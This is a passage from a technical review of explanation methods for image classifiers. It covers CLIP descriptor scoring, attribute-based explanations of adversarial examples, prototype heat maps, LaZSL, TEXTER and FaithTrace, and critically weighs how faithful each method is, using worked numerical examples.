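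Another experiment in the same paper addresses part of this problem. Moayeri and colleagues took images of one variety within a class and measured how well the class name, with and without the correct attribute, distinguished them from images of other classes. Adding "molten" to "cake" improved average precision, a measure of how well a score ranks the right images first, by more than 40 points. The class name was present both times, so the improvement came from the attribute. However, some of the attributes are themselves names. The method raised accuracy on king penguins in the class "bird" from 46% to 74%, but CLIP can recognise "king penguin" as a name without relying on any visible property.

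The lists can also be repetitive. For one pear photograph, the top four phrases were "pear smoothie", "pear juice", "smooth pear" and "pear puree", which amount to roughly one reason. The language model also introduces errors, though apparently few. Moayeri and colleagues checked 300 of its answers by hand and found 2.7% uninformative and none wrong. Elsewhere, they found that it had listed the gibbon, an ape, as a kind of monkey. They consider such overlaps useful, because a reader who sees "gibbon" under both apes and monkeys can expect gibbons to be misclassified. Plain CLIP classified only 14% of gibbons correctly as apes, compared with 93.5% of other apes.

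The choice of k involves a trade-off between overall accuracy and accuracy on the worst classes. Lowering k from the full number of phrases improves both at first. Below a certain point, overall accuracy falls while accuracy on the worst classes keeps improving. With k at 1, each class is scored only by its best-matching phrase. This helps with an unusual pear, which may match only one phrase for its class, but it also means a single misleading phrase can change the prediction for an ordinary photograph. A second setting, λ, allows finer control by blending the top-k average with the average over all phrases.

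Changing k moves errors between typical and unusual images. This doesn't show whether explanations reduce accuracy, because every value of k produces a list of phrases. Changing k also affects how much a person has to read, but Moayeri and colleagues chose 16 because it did slightly better than 8, the only other value they tried before the main tests.

### Testing the descriptions separately

Removing class names is a harsh test, because "long tail" means less when CLIP has no animal to relate it to. Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2024) designed a milder test in *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?*, using the class name only once and leaving it out of all the descriptors. The score combines the similarity to the name, multiplied by an adjustable weight, with the average similarity to the descriptors. The name is still available, but averaging many versions of it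 can no longer improve the result.

Under these conditions, DCLIP's descriptors added almost nothing. Even with the best weight for each dataset, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 62.0% on ImageNet and from 51.7% to 51.8% on CUB. Accuracy on the satellite images rose more, by 2.4 points.

Ma and colleagues think the problem lies in the choice of descriptors. For example, "is a seabird" fits both an albatross and a penguin, while "sailing through the air" distinguishes them. Their method first uses class names to find the three most likely classes for an image. It then looks up how strongly CLIP matched each available phrase to sample photographs of these classes, and keeps the phrases that best distinguish each class from the other two. With five selected phrases per class, accuracy on CUB rose to 53.8%.

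With the weight of the class name also set to zero, descriptors written by a language model for each class scored 11.7% on ImageNet and 3.5% on CUB, while the selected descriptors scored 50.1% and 41.5%. These are large improvements, but the class names had already reduced the choice to three, and guessing among three classes could score up to about 33%. The selection also requires labelled photographs of every class and does not check whether a phrase is true. If CLIP matches "red wings" more strongly to photographs of one brown bird than to those of rival classes, "red wings" can become part of that bird's description.

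CLIP responds weakly to descriptors, but it doesn't ignore such words altogether. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) changed one detail in image captions and measured how often a model scored the original above the altered version. For CLIP ViT-B/16, the rate was 95% when the change affected the object, 83% for a colour and 66% for a number. The bird test is harder because the correct colour must score above five wrong ones instead of one. If each of the five comparisons succeeded independently 83% of the time, all five would succeed 39% of the time (0.83⁵), about the same as the 38% that Baron and colleagues found for the colours of birds. This estimate is rough because the images differ and the five comparisons aren't really independent.

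The results also depend on the model. The two base versions of SigLIP, a later model of the same general type, gave the original caption the higher score only 46% to 49% of the time, no better than guessing. A list of descriptors that is meaningful for CLIP could therefore be meaningless for another model that produces explanations in the same format.

Recent work also derives descriptions from photographs. In *Zero-Shot Fine-Grained Image Classification Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), one model describes ten photographs of each class and another merges these descriptions into one. This avoids mistakes such as describing a wasp instead of a scooter, but it requires photographs of every new class.

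In July 2026, *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* tested both sources of descriptions on ImageNet. With descriptors from a language model, removing the class name reduced accuracy from 59.5% to 15.5%, partly because the language model describes a class in general rather than the target images. For example, it lists "red" for strawberries, but the strawberries in ImageNet-Sketch are all colourless line drawings. The paper's alternative scores a large pool of attributes against the target images and keeps the best ones for each class. This raised accuracy without class names to 23.8%, and the improvement also held on four altered versions of ImageNet. Reselecting from the language model's own attributes also helped, so the gain came from how the attributes were selected. However, 23.8% is still less than half of CLIP's accuracy with the class name in the prompt.

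## Locating the matched properties in the image

DCLIP compares every phrase with the whole photograph, and ALE computes its attribute scores from features of the whole image. A high score for "red beak" therefore doesn't show that the beak produced it. A red flower behind the bird could also raise the score, as could the general look of a species that usually has a red beak.

Researchers have tried to solve this by tying each property to a place in the image. One approach uses a separate network to find the place after the classifier has made its decision. Another makes location part of the match score. Both can draw a box around the beak, but only in the second does the beak's location affect the classifier's decision.

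### Marking attributes with an object detector

An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a network predict the wrong class. Gulshad, Metzen and colleagues (2019) used attributes to explain such mistakes in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples with Attributes*. They perturbed each image in small steps, moving every pixel in the direction that increased the classifier's error, and kept the total change per pixel below a limit ε. Gulshad, Akata and colleagues (2019) later used the same design in *Understanding Misclassifications by Attributes*, as did Gulshad and Smeulders (2020) in *Explaining with Counter Visual Attributes and Examples*.

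The design combines three models. A general classifier predicts the class directly. An attribute-based classifier takes image features from the general classifier's network, turns them into attribute scores with a matrix W, as ALE does, and picks the class whose row in the attribute table is nearest. A ready-made object detector, Faster R-CNN, draws a box wherever it finds one of the selected attributes. The detector learned 1,600 kinds of object and 400 attributes from a separate collection of annotated photographs.

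A rule decides which attributes to show. Let y* be the true class and y the class predicted after the perturbation. A_i is the score of attribute i on the clean image, and Â_i is its score on the perturbed image. The rule picks the attributes with the largest values of

A_i − φ_i(y) for the clean image

Â_i − φ_i(y*) for the perturbed image

All three papers describe these as the attributes that change most under the perturbation, but the formulas never compare A_i with Â_i. Suppose a photograph of a cardinal scores 0.8 for "red beak" and 0.7 for "crested head", and the table gives the pine grosbeak 0.1 for both. The rule ranks the beak first because its scores differ by 0.7, while the crest's differ by 0.6. If the perturbation lowers the photograph's beak score to 0.7 and its crest score to 0.2, the crest score has changed five times as much, but the beak still ranks first. The rule therefore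 finds where the photograph's scores differ most from the other class's description, which is a reasonable way to contrast two classes but doesn't identify what changed the prediction.

Gulshad and Smeulders call the attributes of the other class counter-attributes. The explanation is that the bird is a cardinal because it has a crested head and a red beak, and that it would be a pine grosbeak if it had a plain head and a black beak. The explanation also includes a counter-example, the photograph from the other class whose attribute scores are closest to those of the perturbed image. This method retrieved male red-breasted mergansers for a male mallard and female ones for a female mallard, whereas random picks from the class could be of either sex.

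### Clean, perturbed and adversarially trained

On clean images, the selected attributes fitted the true class, and the detector usually marked them in sensible places. For a painted bunting, they were a red belly and a blue head. After the perturbation, the general classifier predicted a herring gull, and the selected attributes became a white belly and a white head. The detector still marked attributes that both classes shared, such as a long tail in another example, but it usually drew no box for attributes that only the wrong class had. In one example from Gulshad and Smeulders, it marked a "black tail" in the wrong place on a bird that didn't have one.

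In a third condition, the general classifier was also trained on perturbed images, a defence known as adversarial training. The attributes then fitted the true class again. On AWA2 with ε at 0.12, adversarial training raised accuracy on perturbed images from about 5% to 83% and lowered it on clean images from about 93% to 89%.

Some of the numerical evidence is close to circular. Gulshad and colleagues report that the attribute scores of most misclassified images were nearer to the wrong class's row than to the true class's row. But the attribute-based classifier picks the class whose row is nearest, so any image it misclassifies must be nearer to a wrong class's row.

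The attributes also come from a different classifier than the one under attack. On clean images the two are about equally accurate on AWA2, but on CUB the attribute-based classifier scored 76.9% and the general one 81.0%. With ε at 0.01, the general classifier's accuracy on CUB fell to 31%, while the attribute-based classifier lost only about 20 points. So on at least a quarter of the bird photographs, the attribute-based classifier was right and the general one was wrong, and the attribute scores can't explain the general classifier's mistakes on those photographs.

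Gulshad and colleagues think the attribute-based classifier held up better because bird species share so many attributes that many scores have to change before the prediction does. But they aimed the perturbations only at the general classifier, which could also explain the difference.

### Why the box may be in the wrong place

The detector receives only the photograph and the name of the attribute, and nothing from the classifier's calculation. If red leaves in the background raise the classifier's score for "red belly", and the bird also has a red belly, the detector will put its box on the belly. The box is evidence that the bird has a red belly, but not that the belly affected the score.

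The perturbation leaves the bunting's belly red, but the classifier's scores now favour "white belly", and the detector finds no white belly in the image. This casts doubt on whether the scores measure what their names describe. The counter-attributes have the same problem. The perturbation doesn't give the cardinal a plain head or a black beak, so it can't show that the classifier would call a real bird with those features a pine grosbeak.

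A missing box could still be a useful warning that the classifier's reasons don't fit the photograph. But a box can also be missing because the attribute isn't among the detector's 400, or because the attribute, like "timid", isn't visible. The warning would probably fail if someone designed the perturbation to fool the detector as well as the classifier.

### Similarity maps inside the network

Xu, Xian and colleagues (2020), in *Attribute Prototype Network for Zero-Shot Learning*, find the locations with the classifier's own image features. Their network (APN) computes a feature vector f_ij(x) for each position (i, j) in the image. It also learns one vector p_k for each attribute k, called a prototype, and compares it with every position:

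M_ij^k = p_k · f_ij(x)

The values M_ij^k form a similarity map. The highest value in the map is the network's estimate of the attribute, and its position is the attribute's location. Training moves this value towards the attribute's entry in the class's attribute table, so it doesn't require labels for the locations of parts such as the beak. One extra penalty discourages attributes of different body parts from relying on the same features, and another keeps each map concentrated around its peak.

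A later version, which Xu, Xian and colleagues (2022), in *Attribute Prototype Network for Any-Shot Learning*, describe, also crops the photograph to the region that the maps highlight. It adds the crop's class score to that of the full image. The table shows how each addition affected the results on CUB:

| Version | Accuracy on unseen birds | Body parts located correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Class score only | 70.0% | 30.7% |
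| With prototypes | 71.5% | 35.2% |
| With the penalty that separates body parts | 71.8% | 49.0% |
| With the penalty for spread-out maps | 72.0% | 52.8% |
| With the added crop | 75.0% | 53.4% |

A part counts as located if a box at the map's peak, with a quarter of the bird's width and height, overlaps enough with the part's true box. The final version found the head 68.7% of the time but the back only 29.4%, about the same as the version without prototypes. A network trained on the true positions averaged 73.6%. APN's average rises to 79.9% with larger boxes, but each has half the area of the box around the whole bird, so they are hard to misplace.

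Locating parts better barely improved accuracy. The two penalties together raised part localisation by 17.6 points but accuracy by only 0.5, while the crop raised accuracy by 3 points and localisation by 0.6. If the classifier relied on the places that the maps show, one might expect such a large improvement in the maps to raise accuracy more.

The class score helps to explain this because it doesn't include the prototypes. The score is g(x)′Vφ(y), where g(x) is the average of the feature vectors over all positions and V is a matrix that works like ALE's W. The prototypes influence the features during training, and in the later version they also determine the crop. But the map for "red beak" and its contribution to the score come from different vectors.

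Suppose an image has only two positions, a beak with features (3, 1) and a branch with features (0, 5). If the prototype for "red beak" is (1, 0), the map is 3 at the beak and 0 at the branch, so the box goes on the beak. Suppose also that the column of V for "red beak" is (0, 1). The attribute score is then the average of 1 and 5, which is 3. The explanation would show the beak, even though the branch contributes 2.5 of that 3.

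Each position's real contribution to an attribute's score can be mapped, because g(x) is an average over positions and the score therefore splits exactly into one part per position. CAM, an older heat-map method from which Grad-CAM developed, shows this split. Xu and colleagues used CAM for the version without prototypes, and its maps spread over the whole bird and located only 30.7% of the parts. These blurry maps show how that version computed its attribute scores, whereas the sharper maps show a side task of the full network. CAM maps of the full network would show whether training with prototypes had also moved the class score's evidence to the right body parts.

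Xu and colleagues also ran two user studies on animal and scene photographs, with ten computer science students in each. In one, students judged APN's map to be more accurate than the CAM map in 76.0% of comparisons and more accurate than the Grad-CAM map in 74.4%. In the other, students saw three maps for one attribute and chose its name from two options. They were right 89.0% of the time with APN, 60.0% with Grad-CAM and 55.0% with CAM, compared with 50% for guessing. People can clearly read APN's maps, but the studies measure plausibility and don't test whether the highlighted regions affected the class.

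The attribute estimates may also be less informative than their accuracy suggests. In the 2020 paper, they were right 85.7% of the time on unseen birds. But a CUB photograph has only about 28 of the 312 attributes, so if every attribute counts equally, always answering "absent" would be right about 90% of the time.

The maps are still more informative about the network than a separate detector's boxes. In one photograph of a rat, the map for "stripes" highlighted the bars of its cage, revealing a mistake in how the network recognises stripes. A detector that recognised stripes correctly would have hidden this mistake.

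### Matching crops to phrases by optimal transport

*Interpretable Zero-Shot Learning with Locally-Aligned Vision-Language Model* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2025) introduces LaZSL, which makes location part of the score. Like DCLIP, LaZSL starts from CLIP and a list of phrases that GPT-3 wrote for each class. It takes 60 to 90 random crops of each photograph and uses CLIP to compute the similarity between every crop and every phrase. It then uses optimal transport to decide which crops belong with which phrases.

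Optimal transport is the problem of moving goods from suppliers to customers as cheaply as possible, when each supplier has a fixed stock and each customer needs a fixed amount. In LaZSL, the crops are the suppliers and the phrases are the customers. Moving weight from a crop to a phrase costs 1 minus their similarity. Suppose there are two crops and two phrases, with these similarities:

| | "red beak" | "long tail" |
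|---|---|---|
| Crop of the head | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Crop of the tail | 0.22 | 0.28 |

Each crop supplies half of the weight and each phrase receives half. Sending the head's half to "red beak" and the tail's half to "long tail" costs 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.72 = 0.71. The opposite pairing costs 0.79, so the first plan is best. The class score adds up the similarities, each multiplied by the weight T_ij that the plan moves from crop i to phrase j:

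score(y) = Σ_i Σ_j T_ij × sim_ij

In the example, the score is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.29, compared with 0.25 for a simple average of all four similarities. LaZSL computes this score for every class and predicts the class that scores highest. Each term in the sum pairs a phrase with a crop of the image, so "red beak" contributes 0.15, all from the crop of the head. Unlike APN's maps, these pairings are part of the calculation that produces the prediction.

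LaZSL computes the plan with the Sinkhorn algorithm, which is fast but spreads some weight over less similar pairs. The setting λ controls how much weight is spread this way. In the example, λ = 0.1 would put 31% of the weight on the two wrong pairs, and λ = 0.01 almost none. With a large λ, the explanation no longer gives each phrase a clear location.

LaZSL also discards the crops that are less similar than average to the whole photograph. It then replaces each crop's similarity with a mixture of 80% the crop's own similarity and 20% the whole photograph's. Because every phrase receives the same share of the weight, the whole-photograph part adds up to exactly 0.2 times DCLIP's score, and this part of the explanation names properties without locating them in the image.

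Chen and colleagues use the same mixture in the transport costs to make the plan less sensitive to noisy crops. But a phrase's similarity to the whole photograph is the same for every crop, so adding it can't favour one crop over another. The mixture only shrinks the differences between crops by a fifth, which changes the plan in the same way as a larger λ.

### How local the matches are

LaZSL's "local" crops are large. Each side is at least 0.6 times the shorter side of the photograph, so a crop of a square photograph covers at least 36% of its area. A crop matched to "red beak" may well contain half the bird. Chen and colleagues chose 0.6 because it gave the best accuracy.

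As in DCLIP, every phrase also contains the class name, so a crop can match "a cardinal, which has a red beak" just by showing a cardinal.

Optimal transport also gives every phrase a location, even if the property isn't visible in the image. Suppose the bird's tail is hidden, and the second crop shows a branch with similarities of 0.22 to "red beak" and 0.21 to "long tail". The best plan still matches the head to "red beak", which leaves the branch matched to "long tail". The score drops from 0.29 to 0.255, so the missing tail counts against the class, but the explanation would still show the branch as the tail's location.

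### What LaZSL's accuracy shows

These accuracies are for CLIP ViT-B/16. Oxford Pets contains images of cat and dog breeds, and Places365 contains images of scenes. CuPL is another method that uses descriptions written by a language model.

| Dataset | CLIP | DCLIP | WaffleCLIP | CuPL | LaZSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 66.7% | 67.9% | 68.1% | 69.6% | 69.2% |
| CUB | 56.0% | 57.1% | 56.9% | 56.4% | 60.3% |
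| Oxford Pets | 88.1% | 86.9% | 86.5% | 91.1% | 87.4% |
| Food101 | 88.4% | 88.5% | 89.1% | 89.0% | 89.7% |
| Places365 | 39.3% | 40.3% | 40.8% | 39.8% | 42.0% |
| Average | 67.7% | 68.1% | 68.3% | 69.2% | 69.7% |

LaZSL had the best average accuracy, and its largest gain over CLIP was on birds, where small details matter most. CuPL did better than LaZSL on ImageNet and on pets. On pets, LaZSL scored slightly below plain CLIP with all three CLIP versions that Chen and colleagues tried. LaZSL takes 0.070 seconds per image, compared with 0.015 for DCLIP.

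On four altered or unusually difficult versions of ImageNet, LaZSL averaged 60.9% and CuPL 60.0%. CuPL matched or beat LaZSL on three of them, but LaZSL scored 56.2% to CuPL's 50.8% on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that ordinary classifiers tend to get wrong.

Chen and colleagues also tested the parts of LaZSL by adding them in stages to their DCLIP baseline, which scored 57.8% on CUB in this test. Adding crops and optimal transport raised the score to 59.0%, discarding the less similar crops raised it to 60.0%, and mixing in the whole photograph raised it to 60.3%. The comparison doesn't include a version that uses the crops without matching them to phrases, so some of the gain may come from averaging over many views of the photograph, much as WaffleCLIP gains from averaging over many random phrases. Replacing LaZSL's descriptors with random words would be another useful control.

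The evidence for the explanations themselves consists of example pictures. In one, LaZSL recognises a scissor-tailed flycatcher and lists "a long, forked tail" among the reasons. A proper test would cover the tail, recompute the score, and check whether that phrase's contribution falls more than when a patch of the same size is covered elsewhere. CUB's body-part positions would allow this test to be repeated for thousands of birds.

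### Better heat maps and better accuracy together

LICO, from 2023, uses optimal transport only during training. It trains an ordinary image classifier using CLIP's text network. Each class gets a prompt made of its name and several learned vectors. One penalty trains the classifier to place images close together in feature space when their classes' prompts are close together. Another uses optimal transport to align the classifier's feature maps, the outputs of its individual channels, with the parts of the prompt. After training, the classifier no longer needs the text network, so it runs as fast as it would without LICO.

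Lei, Li and colleagues report in *LICO* that this improved classification accuracy and the heat maps that existing methods draw for the classifier. They evaluate the maps partly by insertion score. The test starts from an image with its content removed, restores the pixels in the map's order of importance, and tracks the probability of the class. A high score means that the probability recovers after only the top-ranked pixels are restored. On ImageNet, the insertion score of Grad-CAM rose from 53.5 to 57.1. Three other heat-map methods gained between 0.5 and 1.2 points.

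Insertion is better evidence of faithfulness than part localisation or user studies, because it measures how the prediction changes when the image is changed. But here it compares two different networks, so if the LICO network works better on incomplete images or makes more confident predictions, its score will rise even if its maps are no more faithful. Restoring the pixels in random order for both networks would show how much of the gain is unrelated to the maps.

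The joint improvement also doesn't show that a classifier can explain its predictions with named properties without losing accuracy. Apart from the class name, LICO's prompts consist of learned vectors without names. A heat map for "cardinal" can highlight the beak, but it doesn't show whether the colour or the shape mattered. LICO's training also used CLIP's text network, which the baseline's did not, and that extra information could have improved accuracy whether or not the maps became more faithful.

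## Describing the decisions of an already trained classifier

LaZSL gives the classifier a new match score, and LICO trains it differently. But the network that needs explaining is often already in use. Four methods published between 2023 and 2026 describe such a network in words without changing its weights, so its predictions stay the same. It remains uncertain whether the descriptions match how the network reached its predictions.

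An ordinary classifier matches image features to class vectors, and the entries in both are unnamed. To describe them in words, each of the four methods learns a map between the classifier's vectors and those of a text network.

### Mapping image features to CLIP

Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, passed ImageNet photographs through both the classifier and CLIP. If h(x) holds the classifier's features for a photograph and c(x) is CLIP's vector for it, they chose the matrix A and the vector b that minimise the average of

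‖A h(x) + b − c(x)‖²

This affine map, called an aligner, translates the classifier's features into CLIP's space, where cosine similarity can compare them with the vector of any phrase. The classifier needs no text in its training. Moayeri and colleagues kept the aligner this simple to change the content of the features as little as possible. For many pairs of networks, such a map accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the target's features, and about a fifth of ImageNet's training photographs was enough to fit it.

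The aligned features can recognise classes from their names. Networks trained on ImageNet without labels reached 85% accuracy when sorting photographs into 17 broad groups, but did little better than chance at reading digits. Most networks beat CLIP at naming colours, but that test used eleven plain patches, one per colour.

Similarity to a phrase works well for describing what a collection of photographs contains. For example, Moayeri and colleagues compared ImageNet with ObjectNet, a set of photographs taken in people's homes, on which ImageNet classifiers perform poorly. Similarity to "indoors" was clearly higher for ObjectNet, which helps explain the poor performance.

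They also built a concept bottleneck model, in which a new linear layer predicted ten classes from the similarities to 28 attributes with 93.8% accuracy. When this model misclassified a truck as a ship, the colour blue contributed most to "ship", presumably because of the sky. The contributions are exact, but they explain the new model rather than the original classifier. The similarities also detected colours less reliably than other attributes.

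To describe the original class vectors, Moayeri and colleagues passed them through the aligner and had a language model turn each one into a single word. Human judges found the word relevant to photographs of the class in 92% to 95% of cases, depending on the network. This shows that a class vector contains enough information to roughly identify the class. However, a word like "bird" would pass this test for a robin without explaining why the classifier chose "robin" over another bird.

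### Mapping text to class vectors

Sammani and Deligiannis (2025), in *Zero-Shot Natural Language Explanations*, map in the opposite direction. They start with the names of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and put each into a phrase such as "an image of a tench". A ready-made text network, trained without images, turns the phrase into a vector. A small additional network then turns that vector into ŵ_y, an estimate of the classifier's own class vector w_y. Training minimises

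Σ_y [1 − cos(ŵ_y, w_y)]

over all the classes. It takes about ten seconds and needs no photographs. After training, the small network can place any text in the space of the class vectors, and the image features can be compared with it there.

Sammani and Deligiannis argue that this is more faithful than training a new text network to match the image features, because new class vectors would change the classifier's outputs. Their map is meant to reproduce the existing vectors, but does so only approximately. With ResNet-50, the estimated vectors classified 63.4% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with about 76% for the classifier's own vectors, even though the map was trained on all 1,000 class names.

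To explain a prediction, the method searches for a sentence whose vector is similar to the image features. GPT-2, a small language model, writes the sentence word by word. At each step, the method takes GPT-2's 512 most likely continuations, maps each resulting sentence into the classifier's space, and measures its cosine similarity to the image features. It then adjusts a few extra vectors attached to GPT-2 to make the more similar continuations more likely, and adds the word that GPT-2 now ranks first to the sentence. A separate penalty keeps the language fluent. The method writes 20 sentences this way and keeps the one with the highest CLIP-Score, CLIP's measure of how well a text fits an image. Each explanation takes about 35 seconds.

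In one example, a classifier mistook a leatherback turtle for a volcano, and the sentence mentioned "a bright red glow". In another, the sentence for a jellyfish mentioned glowing. Sammani and Deligiannis then looked through the training photographs and found that most of the jellyfish in them glow.

### Tests on 38 classifiers

The map is trained only on class names, so its behaviour on new text needs testing. For each of 38 classifiers, Sammani and Deligiannis trained it on 900 ImageNet classes and used it to produce vectors for the other 100. When all 1,000 classes were possible answers, their method was more accurate on the new classes than that of Christensen and colleagues for 37 of the 38 classifiers. With ResNet-50, their method's accuracy on the new classes was 33.3%, compared with 13.0% for the Christensen method, but its accuracy on the 900 training classes was lower, at 66.8%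 compared with 74.2%.

ResNet-50 was the best case, and accuracy on the new classes stayed below 10% for 21 of the classifiers. Accuracy was between 33% and 58% when only the 100 new classes were possible answers, so the map generalizes to new names. But the map was trained only on names of things, while explanations consist largely of properties, such as "glowing".

For BEiT-L, a large transformer network, the best-matching concept for a photograph of a tench was "10 legs". Sammani and Deligiannis suggest that the network processes the fish in patches and mistakes its fins for legs. The map may also have put "10 legs" in the wrong place. With this classifier, the map recognised only 10.8% of images from new classes in the harder test.

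They tested concepts like these by adding the 15 best-matching ones to the class name and estimating the class vector again. Accuracy rose by 5 to 11 points on all 38 classifiers, which they take as evidence of faithfulness. But they had chosen the concepts for their similarity to the image features, so adding them would move the class vector towards those features anyway. A comparison with random concepts would be useful, since random words worked about as well as real descriptors for CLIP.

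For the full sentences, they tested nine classifiers on 1,000 images and compared the results with four models trained on ImageNet-X, a dataset of explanations that describe the distinctive physical features of ImageNet classes. They used three kinds of measure:

- CLIP-Score measures how well the sentence fits the photograph.
- LPIPS measures how different the photograph looks from a new image that an image generator makes from the sentence, so lower is better.
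- Feature cosine compares the classifier's features for the photograph and the generated image.

The table shows four of the nine classifiers. "Trained" is the best result among the four trained models, and "search" is the new method.

| Classifier | CLIP-Score, trained | CLIP-Score, search | LPIPS, trained | LPIPS, search | Feature cosine, trained | Feature cosine, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
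| ResNet-50 | 28.53 | 30.56 | 0.716 | 0.706 | 0.710 | 0.708 |
| ViT-B/16 | 28.53 | 30.92 | 0.717 | 0.710 | 0.450 | 0.425 |
| DINOv2-B | 28.53 | 30.15 | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.362 | 0.314 |
| BEiT-L | 28.53 | 30.04 | 0.715 | 0.716 | 0.440 | 0.372 |

The search has the higher CLIP-Score on all nine classifiers, but it uses CLIP-Score to pick the final sentence out of 20. Unlike CLIP-Score and LPIPS, feature cosine involves the classifier, and the best trained model beat the search on that measure for all nine. Sammani and Deligiannis call cosine a poor measure because it ignores the length of the vectors, but their training and search both rely on it.

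I doubt that feature cosine measures faithfulness either way.

Feature cosine may also be high for sentences that don't describe how a classifier decided. The trained models scored highest on it, but their CLIP-Scores are identical for all nine classifiers, which suggests that they wrote the same sentences regardless of the classifier.

### Why similarity is not influence

Both methods search for text that resembles the image features, but a classifier may compute a feature and give it no weight in the decision. Suppose a photograph of a wolf in snow has the features h = (3, 1), and the class vector for "wolf" is w = (0, 2). Suppose the map to text is perfect, with "snow" at (1, 0) and "fur" at (0, 1).

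| Phrase | Cosine similarity to the image | Contribution to the wolf score |
|---|---|---|
| snow | 0.95 | 3 × 0 = 0 |
| fur | 0.32 | 1 × 2 = 2 |

A search by similarity would explain the prediction with "snow", even though removing all the snow from the features would leave the score at 2 and removing the fur would reduce it to 0. The mistake comes from leaving w out of the comparison. A better map wouldn't fix it, because the map in the example has no errors.

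The two vectors can differ a lot in real networks too. Boubekki and Clemmensen found an average cosine of only about 0.5 between class vectors and the features of images in the class. A similarity search can also hide a real problem. If a classifier did rely on snow to recognise wolves, the search might return "fur" for a close-up.

### TEXTER

Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, respond by isolating the features that matter before looking for words. Their method, TEXTER, appeared in December 2025 and works as follows:

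1. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses the classifier's features as eight times as many units, of which only a tenth are active for any one image.
2. Integrated Gradients, an existing technique, measures each unit's contribution to the class score. It raises all the units from zero to their actual values in 100 steps, averages the derivative of the score along the way, and multiplies each unit's average by its value.
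3. TEXTER keeps the six units with the largest contributions and synthesises a "concept image" that activates them as strongly as possible.
4. It passes crops of the concept image through the classifier and an aligner like that of Text-To-Concept, and selects the phrases most similar to the result.

The phrases come from a bank of 130 per class. GPT-3.5 writes 100 of them from the class name alone, and a model that also receives the photograph writes the other 30.

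In the wolf example, step 2 gives snow 3 × 0 = 0 and fur 1 × 2 = 2, so TEXTER would select fur. If the concept image then had features (0, 5), "fur" would have a similarity of 1 and "snow" 0. In a real example, Text-To-Concept explained the prediction "cat" with "cushions", while TEXTER explained it with "whisker spots".

The six chosen units are a small fraction of those active. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so its autoencoder has 16,384 units, of which about 1,600 are active at a time. Yamauchi and colleagues do not report how much of the class score the six units contribute, but they do report how often the classifier assigns the concept image to the original class. This was 83% for ResNet-50 and 99% for ViT, a standard transformer, compared with 11% for ViT without the autoencoder. For a ResNet-50 pretrained without labels using DINO, it was 48%, so about half of the concept images did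 not produce the prediction they were meant to explain.

Most of the evidence for the phrases depends on which images they are compared with. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, TEXTER's phrases had a higher CLIP-Score than Text-To-Concept's when compared with TEXTER's concept images (0.238 vs. 0.231), but a lower one when compared with the original photographs (0.311 vs. 0.317). As one would expect, each method outscored the other on the images it had used to choose its phrases. Yamauchi and colleagues acknowledge that such measures don't test whether the classifier used the evidence described.

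Another test changes the photograph. A segmentation network marks the region that fits each phrase, and the test either adds the marked regions to a blank image (insertion) or removes them from the photograph (deletion), tracking the class score. A good explanation has a high insertion score and a low deletion score. These results cover 100 photographs of everyday scenes:

| Classifier | Insertion, random phrases | Insertion, Text-To-Concept | Insertion, TEXTER | Deletion, random phrases | Deletion, Text-To-Concept | Deletion, TEXTER |
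|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.469 | 0.476 | 0.508 | 0.278 | 0.274 | 0.246 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.482 | 0.481 | 0.490 | 0.300 | 0.308 | 0.280 |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 0.508 | 0.498 | 0.549 | 0.338 | 0.338 | 0.288 |
| ViT | 0.384 | 0.390 | 0.405 | 0.292 | 0.292 | 0.270 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 0.432 | 0.447 | 0.470 | 0.319 | 0.328 | 0.293 |

Text-To-Concept's phrases did about as well as phrases drawn at random from the bank, which supports the objection that a phrase can be similar to an image's features without influencing the classifier's decision. TEXTER did best on every classifier, though on ResNet-50 it led by less than 0.01 on insertion.

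Some of TEXTER's advantage may come from using the class being explained. Many of these photographs show several objects, and the bank combined the phrases for all the predicted classes. Text-To-Concept doesn't use the class, so it explained "person" with "sedan shape" when there was a car in the picture. Limiting Text-To-Concept to the phrases for "person" would have been a fairer comparison. The test also can't separate properties that occupy the same region, such as a cat's body and its stripes.

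### FaithTrace

TEXTER uses influence to choose the units but still uses similarity to choose the words. In May 2026, the same researchers pointed out that a concept image can contain elements that played no part in the decision. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, therefore rank the phrases themselves by influence. Their new method, FaithTrace, drops the concept image:

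1. It maps the photograph's features h to CLIP's space with the same kind of aligner, giving a = Ah + b.
2. For each of the 130 phrases, it finds the small change to h that would most increase the cosine similarity between a and the phrase.
3. It computes how fast the class score would rise if the features moved in that direction.
4. It lists the phrases with the highest rates.

Let â and t̂ be the aligned features and the phrase's vector, both scaled to length 1, and let s be their cosine similarity. The direction in step 2 is

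v = A′(t̂ − s â) / ‖a‖

With a linear last layer, the influence in step 3 is w · v / ‖v‖, which is the slope (directional derivative) of the class score in the direction v.

In the wolf example, where no alignment is needed, the direction for "fur" is (−0.32, 0.95) and its influence is 1.9. For "snow", the direction is (0.32, −0.95) and the influence is −1.9. FaithTrace therefore ranks the phrases correctly, but the influence of "snow" is misleading, because snow has no effect on the score. It is negative because the features can become more similar to "snow" by losing fur. So a negative influence doesn't always mean that the property counts against the class.

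The influence also doesn't show whether the property is in the photograph. If the wolf's fur were completely hidden, the features would be (3, 0) and the wolf score would be 0, yet the influence of "fur" would rise slightly, to 2.0. NIWT's neuron importances had the same weakness. FaithTrace relies on its bank for phrases that fit the photograph, but 100 of the 130 phrases come from the class name alone.

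This matters for one of the paper's examples, where a classifier mistook a jay for a little blue heron. Text-To-Concept's explanation was "bird in motion", while FaithTrace's was "wetland habitat", and most training photographs of that heron show wetlands. "Wetland habitat" may well describe what the classifier associates with herons. It is weaker evidence that a wetland background caused this error, because the phrase could have a high influence even for a jay in a garden.

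### How FaithTrace was tested

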